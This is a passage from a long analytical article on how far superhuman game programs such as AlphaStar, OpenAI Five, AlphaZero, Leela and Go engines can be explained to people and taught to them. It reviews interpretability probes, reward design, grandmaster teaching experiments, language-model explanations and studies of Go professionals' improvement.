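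AlphaStar also won those games with a wider view of the map than a player using a camera has. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera and found it almost as strong on an internal leaderboard. From this, DeepMind concluded that click rate, reaction time and the wider view did not explain the wins. But the test could not rule out speed, because the camera restricted only what the program could see, not its bursts of fast actions. Vinyals and colleagues later found that the view does matter, at least for the imitator, which won 96% of its games against the game's own "elite" opponent without a camera and 87% with one.

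MaNa's comments also suggest that execution mattered. He said he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. If AlphaStar made few such mistakes, he lost part of his usual advantage whatever its strategy.

#### The restricted version

The version in the *Nature* paper had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind set these limits in consultation with TLO, who joined the project and is an author of the paper. He wrote that the program felt "very different" from the one in January. He said its control was excellent but no longer seemed superhuman, and that it sometimes missed something when he attacked in several places at once.

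This AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server. DeepMind ranked it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players in Europe. The ratings differed by race:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Share of players below it | Players above it, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 60 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 130 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 220 |

TLO's rating over 200 recent games was about 6,336, so the restricted program, playing its best race, was about level with a professional whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0. The limits may not explain the whole difference, because TLO had played the earlier match with a race that wasn't his usual one, and the restricted program had to handle three races and four maps instead of one of each.

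A better test is to change only the action limit. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under different limits and rated them on the scale used in the experiment with human data.

| Actions allowed, compared with the normal limit | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the program's speed lowered its result by only four points, so giving more orders helped it very little within this range. Removing the limit made it worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions may have spent their training perfecting small fights instead of learning a wider range of strategies. If so, the January version, which had looser limits, may have relied more on its control than the later one.

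This experiment separates strategy from speed but not from precision. At half speed, AlphaStar's clicks still land exactly on the chosen target, which no person manages for a whole game. Nobody has published a version that misclicks as often as a professional, so we can't say how much of AlphaStar's strength came from its strategy.

### What OpenAI Five could choose and what it earned

OpenAI Five learned its actions without recordings of human games. After the OG match, OpenAI reported that it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself by April 2019. It played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest.

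OpenAI Five didn't play the full game. It played with only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI banned several items that let one player control extra units. Some of its choices, including which items to buy and which abilities to improve first, followed hand-written rules. Human players think hard about what to buy, but anyone with the rules could have predicted OpenAI Five's purchases.

For everything else, OpenAI designed a detailed reward. A game of Dota 2 often takes 45 minutes, and learning from the result alone would leave the program to work out which of about 20,000 steps had helped. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists what the program earned along the way. A win was worth 5 points to each hero. Destroying one of the enemy's outer towers was worth 2.25, and a hero who died lost 1. Heroes also earned small amounts for gold and experience. OpenAI multiplied every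 reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the start. An outer tower was therefore worth 1.35 points after ten minutes and 0.81 after twenty.

OpenAI Five earned a larger reward for destroying a tower early because OpenAI scaled rewards by a factor that shrank over the game. Heroes become so powerful later in the game that they collect gold and kill enemies much faster, and OpenAI added the factor to stop those late rewards from swamping the early ones. The factor may only have balanced early and late rewards, so it may not explain why OpenAI Five attacked early.

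OpenAI also trained a small version that earned rewards only for winning and losing. Its rating reached 155, compared with about 105 for a simple scripted program and 254 for the version that beat OG. It seemed weaker at the start of games but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. This supports the idea that the detailed reward shaped OpenAI Five's early play, but it isn't conclusive because OpenAI also lengthened the time horizon for rewards from three minutes to an hour.

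OpenAI Five's detailed reward limited surprises in a different way from AlphaStar's human recordings. OpenAI Five could move its heroes in ways no human team would, but it earned points for things that players already agreed were good. A plan that gave up gold, towers and lives for half an hour to win at the end would have lowered its reward for almost the whole game. Surprises were more likely to be about when to attack or which hero should get the gold.

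### OpenAI Five's strategies

Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases in Dota 2. Each team has a safe lane, where it can collect gold in relative safety near its own towers. OpenAI Five repeatedly abandoned its own safe lane to take over the enemy's. OpenAI (2018) notes that professionals had developed the same tactic a few years earlier and that most now used it. The commentator and former professional Blitz said he had played for eight years before a top team explained it to him. Experts could explain this strategy at once because they already used it, much as chess players recognised the Berlin Defence in AlphaZero's games.

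The safe-lane tactic is also some of the best evidence that OpenAI Five didn't win on reflexes alone. Players earn gold by landing the final blow on a creep, which takes good timing. Blitz watched the June 2018 version and judged its skill at this to be about average among all Dota players. It still won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team from the top 1%, under heavily simplified rules. Blitz said its teamwork felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

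#### Gold for the support heroes

Human teams usually give most of their gold to one or two heroes who will become very strong later, and leave little for the others, called supports. In June 2018, OpenAI Five gave its supports a lot of gold and experience early on. According to OpenAI, this made the whole team dangerous sooner, so it could win fights and finish the game before the opponents' best heroes grew strong.

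The reward may have encouraged this. OpenAI gradually moved from rewarding each hero for its own achievements to sharing all rewards equally among the five, so gold eventually earned the team the same reward whichever hero picked it up.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that later versions of OpenAI Five concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as people do. Early versions had also sought big fights at almost any opportunity, which led to wins in under 20 minutes or slow defeats, while later ones avoided fighting when they were behind. Some of the program's departures from human practice in June 2018 were therefore not discoveries. In these respects OpenAI Five became more like human players as it got stronger, whereas DeepMind's Go programs predicted professionals' moves less often once they stopped learning from human games.

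#### Constant pressure

The final version still attacked in large groups whenever it had a big advantage. Human teams also group up to attack, so the novelty was how early and how often it did so. It also moved heroes between lanes much more often than human teams do.

OG prepared for this match by choosing unusual heroes and tactics. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, the team thought the program was weak against early ambushes and random events, and hoped to exploit this. OG's early kills in the first game suggest that the team may have been partly right.

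#### Early paid revivals

A dead hero in Dota 2 returns after a wait, or immediately if the player pays gold. The wait is short early in the game, so professionals usually save their gold for items. Against OG, the program paid for revivals surprisingly early. A hand-written rule had made this decision until December 2018, when OpenAI let the program make it instead.

According to Player.One, OpenAI's Greg Brockman offered the explanation on the day of the match that the program generally favours short-term gains. The design of its reward gives some support to this. OpenAI Five earned points when it gained gold and didn't lose them when it spent the gold, so nothing in the reward directly encouraged saving. By the end of training, it gave substantial weight to rewards about 14 minutes ahead, which is far for a program of this kind but well short of a 40-minute game.

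Brockman's explanation is better than one that covers only a single revival because it also applies to other decisions. It implies that OpenAI Five would readily use its most powerful abilities, even though each takes a long time to recharge. OpenAI Five did so, while human players tended to save them for a better opportunity. This doesn't show that the early revivals were good play. OpenAI Five beat OG in the game where the revivals attracted attention, but it might have won more quickly by saving the gold.

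### Reaction times and exact numbers

In June 2018, OpenAI's Dota 2 program reacted much faster than a person. It processed every fourth frame of the game, so it detected an event 1.5 frames late on average and could act one frame later. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), Brockman calculated the total delay as 2.5 frames at 33 milliseconds each, or about 80 milliseconds. Typical human visual reaction time is about 250 milliseconds.

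Before the August 2018 Benchmark match, OpenAI slowed the program's reaction time to 200 milliseconds. OpenAI saw no change in how it played and credited its strength to teamwork. This is weaker evidence than AlphaStar's experiment with action limits because OpenAI didn't report how the slowed version scored against the faster one. The version that beat OG took 217 milliseconds on average to react. Irpan (2019), commenting the day after that match, found its reaction times more believable and thought OG could have had a chance only under radically different restrictions.

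OpenAI Five also kept an advantage in information. At every step it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, including the exact health of every visible hero, while human players have to click around to find much of this. It was notably good at judging when a badly wounded hero could still risk attacking. Human players are usually more cautious in that position, and because their information is less precise, even a professional who understood the habit immediately could lose games by copying it.

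Professionals did learn from OpenAI's earlier one-against-one program, though it reacted in only 67 milliseconds. Dozens of them trained with it, and Blitz said its fast pace had changed how people thought about one-against-one games. People couldn't copy its reflexes, so at least some of its pace must have been usable without them.

### Explanations that the network contradicts

OpenAI Five has no search tree for an expert to examine, but OpenAI trained extra outputs that predict what each hero is about to do. One output estimates whether a hero will soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, two of the program's heroes attacked a tower and this estimate rose. OG's heroes chased them away, and the estimate fell back to zero. Half a minute later the program's creeps destroyed the tower anyway. A commentator who saw the heroes attack and the tower fall could easily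 have described a successful plan, although the output had stopped predicting that the heroes would take part.

The program's choice of heroes could mislead people in a similar way. It placed a low value on Earthshaker, whom human players rate more highly. OpenAI attributes this to the program's trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities, which creates a long wall across the ground. The program used the hero badly in its training games and so learned to rate the hero as weak. An expert unaware of this might have looked for a flaw in the hero that people had missed.

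## Experiments that look for the programs' knowledge and teach it to people

AlphaZero has no extra outputs like the ones that predicted what OpenAI Five's heroes would do next, so researchers have searched the numbers inside its network. They looked first for ideas that chess players already have, and later for ideas that players might learn from AlphaZero.

### Reading human concepts in AlphaZero's network

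A chess network passes each position through a series of layers. Every layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a chess concept from one layer's activations:

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + … + b

The z's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) chose concepts that a computer can calculate, such as whether a player has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. They took up to 100,000 positions from human games, calculated the concept's true value c in each, and set the weights to minimise

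(g − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

averaged over the positions. The first term penalises wrong estimates. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, so that the probe relies on only some of the activations. AlphaZero's own network stayed as it was. The team then tested each probe on 30,000 other positions.

A probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to work out from the board, so the team fitted the same probes to the raw position and to an untrained network. They then looked for concepts that were easier to estimate from the trained network than from either of these.

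The probes could estimate many concepts at least in part, including whether a player was in check, whether the opponent threatened mate in one, and several components of Stockfish 8's evaluation. For most concepts, the estimates stayed poor until about step 32,000 of the million training steps and then improved quickly. In the finished network, most concepts were as easy to estimate halfway through the layers as in any later layer.

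McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a few of these concepts. Early in training, material mattered most to the prediction, and king safety and mobility became important later. A separate formula that used only the number of each kind of piece weighted the pieces at roughly their usual values.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of its training. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood material better, and that later versions improved mainly in judging attacks on the king. He reached these conclusions before he saw the other results, so their agreement with the probe results is good evidence for both.

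A successful probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose moves. For example, probes could estimate Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer. The score also contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, so the network apparently made little use of this information. When the team looked for patterns in the later layers without starting from human concepts, they could not explain most of what they found.

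#### Can the concepts predict a move?

The probes barely help a grandmaster predict AlphaZero's next move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with the same method but different random starting values. They gave each network the position after the first moves of the Ruy Lopez opening, where many players think Black has two equally good replies.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
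|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly preferred one reply, but someone who knew only the training method could not have predicted which. This differs from the unpredictability in claim (b), where a weaker observer can't predict a stronger player's moves. If both replies are equally good, an observer could understand the position perfectly and still guess wrong.

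AlphaZero's first moves also became easier to predict as it got stronger. At the start of training, its network spread its probability evenly over all 20 legal first moves. By the end, the spread was equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Top human players' first moves became more varied over time. Until 1800 they nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and by the late twentieth century their choices were equivalent to almost four equally likely moves.

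#### Concepts in unfamiliar positions

The concepts that probes find may also depend on the positions being familiar. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search. They tested probes for six concepts on ordinary positions and on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a random order.

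Probes trained on ordinary positions were between 1 and 12 percentage points less accurate on Chess960. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues' abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, which is more than most of their results show. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than on understanding the concepts abstractly. The drop could also come from the probes, because they, like the network, had learned from ordinary positions.

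Human concepts were harder to find in the deeper layers, which are closest to the choice of move. The accuracy of one kind of probe fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The network may have discarded the concepts by then or combined them into something that a simple probe can't detect.

### Future moves inside the network

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the network's choice changes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used this method on the network of Leela Chess Zero without its search. The test positions were tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead.

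The researchers' main method, activation patching, replaces a few of the network's activations on a puzzle with its activations on an altered version of the position. If the correct move becomes much less probable, the replaced activations mattered to the network's choice. Some of the largest effects came from replacing activations on squares where pieces would land later in the winning line. In these puzzles, Leela's network was therefore using information about future moves to choose the current one.

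McGrath and colleagues had seen a hint of this in AlphaZero. They looked at 12 positions in which their probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's activations seemed to reflect the coming capture, while Stockfish handles captures in its search, not in its evaluation.

This makes it more plausible that an expert who explains a move by what it prepares may be describing something the network computed, at least over a short distance. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position, and that it considers more than one line of play. Hassabis described a much longer span when he remarked that AlphaGo's move 37 was in the right place a hundred or so moves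 later.

Jenner and colleagues could not say how Leela's network looks ahead, and each of their puzzles had only one best line. Even a complete explanation of the look-ahead might not be enough to forecast the network's moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats their tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where a correct answer apparently gets lost inside the network, to see whether the look-ahead fails or something overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors, meaning the network's general habits, override the look-ahead. If so, an observer who found the winning line in the network's activations could still forecast the wrong move.

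### Looking for ideas that people don't have

Probes can find only the concepts that someone has thought to look for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. An idea that separates two such strong versions is unlikely to be elementary. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line that it prefers and other lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v, called a concept vector, that satisfies

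v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, as in a linear probe. Some plans work by avoiding something, and for these the inequality is reversed.

Many vectors satisfy these conditions. The researchers chose the one with the smallest value of |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which keeps most of the weights at zero. A vector of all zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a useful vector must score the preferred line strictly higher. Finding this vector is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The researchers didn't have to specify the concept in advance.

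#### Two filters

A vector found in this way may describe only the position it came from. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for other positions that satisfied the same conditions and used them to try to teach the concept to a weaker player. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with those from training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They eliminated 97.6% of the concepts at this stage.

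The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activation in each set. They kept a concept only if, for every number of patterns, AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the same number of human patterns did. This removed another 27.1% of the concepts, leaving less than 2% of the original ones.

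The novelty filter measures whether a concept is missing from human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters might know an idea but rarely get the chance to play it, so their own results are a better test of whether it was new to them.

#### A bishop's detour

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5. Black advances a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as the grandmaster's, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

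A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is losing if the pawn is still on its starting square.

This is a good explanation of a single move. It compares two positions that differ by one pawn, and anyone with a chess program can check both. It gives a definite reason for a detour that might otherwise look like a waste of time, though it doesn't show that Black has to allow the sacrifice.

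The description of the general concept is much weaker. Schut and colleagues write that it seems to involve "tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses", which would fit many good chess moves. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but said the pawn advance was "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

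#### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each had a different set of three or four concepts and first solved four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

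| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the table also shows how well some of the world's best players could predict AlphaZero. Before studying its solutions, they found its move in a quarter of the puzzles. A random guess among 35 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. The researchers had selected difficult positions, so the same players would probably match AlphaZero far more often in an ordinary game.

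Of the experiments on explaining these programs, this one gives the most direct evidence that people can learn to predict a program's next move better. But several things besides the concepts could have raised the scores.

The most serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. The grandmasters may have learned from a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions that the answer was usually a quiet move they would normally dismiss. They could then have done better on the new puzzles without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. They controlled for the same problem in the student network by training it on random AlphaZero positions, and could have done something similar with people if more world champions had been available.

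The improvement could also be due to luck. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. If studying the solutions had made no difference, there would have been about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten changes were improvements. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. Given those gains and losses, the standard error should be at least 0.3. The improvement is still more likely than not to be real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

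The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood many of the solutions once they saw them. One called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot", and another comment describes the positions as very complicated. If the players learned a concept, they learned it from examples, as a student learns from a coach's collection of puzzles. What they learned may well transfer to new positions, but it doesn't come with an explanation that one player could give another.

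### Explanations in words

Language models can write fluent reasons for any chess move, so the difficulty is judging whether the reasons are good. In 2026, three groups each tried a different test.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test whether an explanation holds beyond the positions it came from. They take a position with a good move and a weaker alternative, and use Stockfish 18 to continue the game in several ways after each. They then show a language model four positions that follow the good move and four that follow the weaker one. The model has to name a feature, or motif, that is present in the first group and absent from the second, and write it as a short program that returns true or false.

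They then run this program on 24 new positions. Eight follow the good move, eight follow the weaker one, and eight begin with the good move but include a later error by White that loses the advantage. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. "Black has a pawn on d6" may perfectly separate the first two groups, but it scores zero if the pawn is also there in all eight positions with the later error.

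Eight leading language models did badly when simply asked for motifs. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. Press and Golubev then had each model build a collection of motifs in advance, keeping only those more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and choose from it. Fable 5's average rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight. The method also raised every model's score in Go, though the best models there gained less.

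A score of 29.6% is hard to interpret. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%, because it would rarely get all eight positions in a group wrong. Real motifs often produce the same answer for a whole group of similar positions, so their average can combine a few very good scores with many zeros. One motif, an advanced White bishop attacking a square next to Black's king, scored 87.5%.

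Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations without knowing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one 61% of the time, with a margin of error that just includes 50%. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, so expert judgment is not a very reliable standard either.

None of this tests whether Stockfish chose the move because of the motif, and Press and Golubev don't say it did. They also mention ACT-Eval, another method from 2026, which splits a commentary into separate claims and checks the factual ones with chess software. This would catch a description of a pin that isn't on the board, but a true statement about the board may still have nothing to do with why the move is good.

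#### A program that explains its own moves

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connect Leela's network to a small language model. Their program, QUEEN, writes an explanation, names its move and predicts how the game should continue. They test the moves by having QUEEN play whole games, and use Stockfish to check the predicted lines for mistakes.

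After 32 games, QUEEN had a Lichess rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. In 1,000 positions from human games, its first move was acceptable 97% of the time, but a third of its predicted lines contained a mistake. Experts can at least correct these explanations, because they can refute a bad line.

QUEEN's prose was less reliable. A language model acting as judge gave it 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player. In this test, as often in people, the ability to play well was separate from the ability to explain well.

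QUEEN doesn't explain Leela's choices either. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's network 54% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues present this as evidence that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela's move and then make up an explanation for it. That seems right, but QUEEN could still be choosing its own move first and making up an explanation afterward.

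#### Do readers play better?

The most practical test is to give people an explanation and watch them play. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to write a short description of Stockfish's plan for a puzzle, which included answers to several possible replies. Thirty university students played puzzles from a chess book with no help, with the book's explanation, or with o3's description.

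Cui and colleagues scored each attempt by the student's estimated chance of winning from the final position. In the harder version of the test, the opponent chose whichever of three replies the student handled worst.

| Help given | Opponent plays the expected reply | Opponent picks the most awkward reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Book's explanation | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| o3's description | 0.604 | 0.513 |
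| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both o3's description and the book's explanation helped the students. They did best with o3's description when the opponent followed the expected line, and with the book's explanation when the opponent didn't. A person who writes a chess book probably anticipates the replies that readers will find confusing.

The students read about the same puzzle they were about to play, so the descriptions could help them by giving away moves that Stockfish had already found. A reader can follow and check the variations in the explanations, but Cui and colleagues did not test whether the students then played better in new puzzles without a description, so there is no evidence that the explanations help with other puzzles.

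A related experiment with language models as the players suggests that variations help more than the names of concepts. Cui and colleagues tested o3 on 100 chess puzzles. It scored 0.622 with no help, 0.611 when given only the names of the concepts involved, such as a fork or king safety, and 0.813 when given a description of Stockfish's plan.

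## What human players learned from the programs

The students who read o3's descriptions played only the puzzle they had just read about. Professional Go players have faced a harder test since strong programs became public in 2017. They study with a program but play tournament games without it, and most of those games soon reach positions nobody has seen before. If professionals now play better in such positions, they have learned more from the programs than specific moves.

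### Better moves and newer ones

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. They treated a smaller gap between the two as a better decision. The comparison required 58 billion alternative game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. They counted a move as novel if it had not appeared before in the recorded games.

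Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. The increase in novel moves may reflect players exploring for themselves or copying programs, because a program's new idea still counts as a novel move when the first professional plays it in a tournament.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares professional games from before and after February 2017, when an update to Leela gave players the first public program at least as good as the best humans. The study used a later program, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves in each of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019.

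Before the update, a professional's average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning probability compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, that loss fell by 0.756 percentage points, or about 30%. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the total given up in the opening fell from about 37 percentage points to 26. Opponents gave up similar amounts, so neither player was in a lost position by move 30. The percentages are Leela Zero's estimates of its own winning chances, which a small lead improves much more than it improves a person's.

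Large mistakes became rarer too. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's winning probability by at least 10 percentage points, and each player made about one fewer error every 18 games. The largest drop in a game shrank by 1.4 percentage points.

Professionals had been improving before 2017, but so slowly that the earlier trend explains very little of the later improvement. The timing of other events is a bigger problem. AlphaGo Master's 60 online games had finished only a month before Leela's update, and AlphaGo played Ke Jie three months after it. We therefore can't determine from a simple before-and-after comparison whether players improved by using a program or by studying AlphaGo's games.

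Choi and colleagues try to avoid this problem by comparing countries. Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.230 to 0.315 percentage points more than Japanese players, depending on the adjustments. Japan had shown less interest in AlphaGo. On a scale where Chinese web searches for it score 100, South Korea scores 97 and Japan 5. But searches by the public are weak evidence of how much professionals trained with programs. Japanese players also improved, so the difference between countries probably understates the programs' effect.

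Age mattered about as much. Players under 28 improved by 0.209 to 0.273 percentage points more than older ones, and those under 20 improved most. Young players tend to get better anyway, but Choi and colleagues found no sign that their opening play had been improving faster than older players' before February 2017.

The scoring is partly circular because Leela Zero works much like the other programs that professionals studied, and South Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero itself. A player who picked up one of its mistakes would appear to have improved. Game results don't have this problem, and they are consistent with the scores. Younger players' chance of winning rose by about 3 percentage points after the update, though some of that could still be ordinary maturing, despite an adjustment for each player's ranking.

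### The opening and the rest of the game

Memorisation should help most in the opening. Choi and colleagues point out that a professional who plays 100 practice games against a program will see similar opening moves 100 times, but may see each later position only once. They found that players improved most in the first 30 moves. They suggest this may also be because early positions are the hardest to judge, so players have the most to learn about them.

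Their results show how much more younger players improved than older ones, by stage of the game. Each figure is an average over all moves up to that stage, so the opening affects every figure and obscures what happened later. The last column removes the opening. For example, averages of 0.209 over the first 30 moves and 0.183 over the first 60 imply an average of 2 × 0.183 − 0.209 = 0.157 for moves 31 to 60.

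| Moves included | Younger players' extra improvement, in percentage points per move | Implied figure for the last 30 of these moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| 1–60 | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| 1–90 | 0.169 | 0.141 |
| 1–120 | 0.156 | 0.117 |

Between moves 61 and 120, younger players' extra improvement was still more than half as large as in the opening. Hardly any memorised sequence lasts that long, so this is some of the better evidence that these players learned something they could use in new positions.

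This is still only a comparison between two age groups that both had access to the programs, and the implied figures are rough. The advantage also seems to fade after move 120. Over the first 180 moves the average is 0.053, which is too small to distinguish from zero. That average excludes many shorter games, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures.

Professionals still make large errors, mostly after the opening. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo to evaluate 200 professional games from 2016 onwards. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points on the board while both sides still had at least a 10% chance of winning. Professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. The rate rose to 5–10% in moves 80 to 150 and approached 15% in moves 170 to 190.

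This pattern could arise because players had memorized the opening and had to work out the rest. It could also arise because positions get more complicated as a game goes on, and players get tired and run short of time. Without the same figures for games before 2016, we can't say how much of the pattern is new.

### Signs of copying

Professionals play more like the programs than they used to. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same study, reports closer agreement with the program's suggestions. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), many players say the first 50 moves of a game are often exactly what a program would suggest. Lee Sedol, now retired, compares this to copying from an answer key and says it is no longer art.

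Agreement with a program's moves is poor evidence of copying on its own, because two strong players often choose the same move independently. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison of 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's more and more often over that period, even though there was no program to copy for nearly all of it. Presumably people were getting better at Go. The steep rise after 2017 is harder to explain without copying.

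Players may also have been copying the same few ideas. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found that AI reduced the diversity of play while advancing knowledge of the game. Novel moves could still have become more common, as Shin and colleagues found, if professionals replaced a variety of old moves with the same new ones.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that professional Go players did not improve as soon as they could copy moves from AlphaGo's games. It concludes that observing a program's moves may not have helped them much, but observing its reasoning seems to have helped. For a Go player, the nearest thing to a program's reasoning is its display of candidate moves, expected replies and winning chances.

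Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that South Korean Go players doing military service, who had no access to an open-source program like AlphaZero, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers probably also had less time to practise, so lack of access may not fully explain the difference.

#### The 3-3 invasion

The early 3-3 invasion shows how hard it is to tell copying from understanding in a single case. The invasion became an ordinary move in professional openings soon after AlphaGo played it. Players could have picked it up from AlphaGo's games or from Baker and Fan's explanation, and from February 2017 they could also try it against Leela and see how the program's estimate of the winning chances changed.

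Its quick spread doesn't tell us which of these mattered most. Go players have changed their openings on somebody else's word before. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a move that was gaining popularity around 1990 and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional games. Some professionals may have worked out for themselves why it was poor, but their play would have changed in the same way if none of them had.

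To test whether professionals also know when not to invade, one could collect positions in which KataGo rates invading far below its best move and count how often professionals invade anyway. A player who had only memorised the move would invade in these positions much more often than one who understood how much influence it gives the opponent.

### Whether the changes lasted

Choi and colleagues studied games up to 2019, and Shin and colleagues studied games up to 2021. More recent studies track what professionals play, which is less direct evidence of whether they are still playing better.

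Beheim analyzed 118,348 games that people played from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. For each year, he measured how much the mix of openings differed from the year before. This difference jumped in 2018 and then returned to its level from before AlphaGo.

The measure tracks how fast openings change, so it also falls when everybody settles on something new, and its return doesn't show that players went back to their old openings. Beheim finds, though, that the main families of openings stayed the same, and he calls the programs' effect modest by historical standards. Japanese players in the early twentieth century changed their openings far more.

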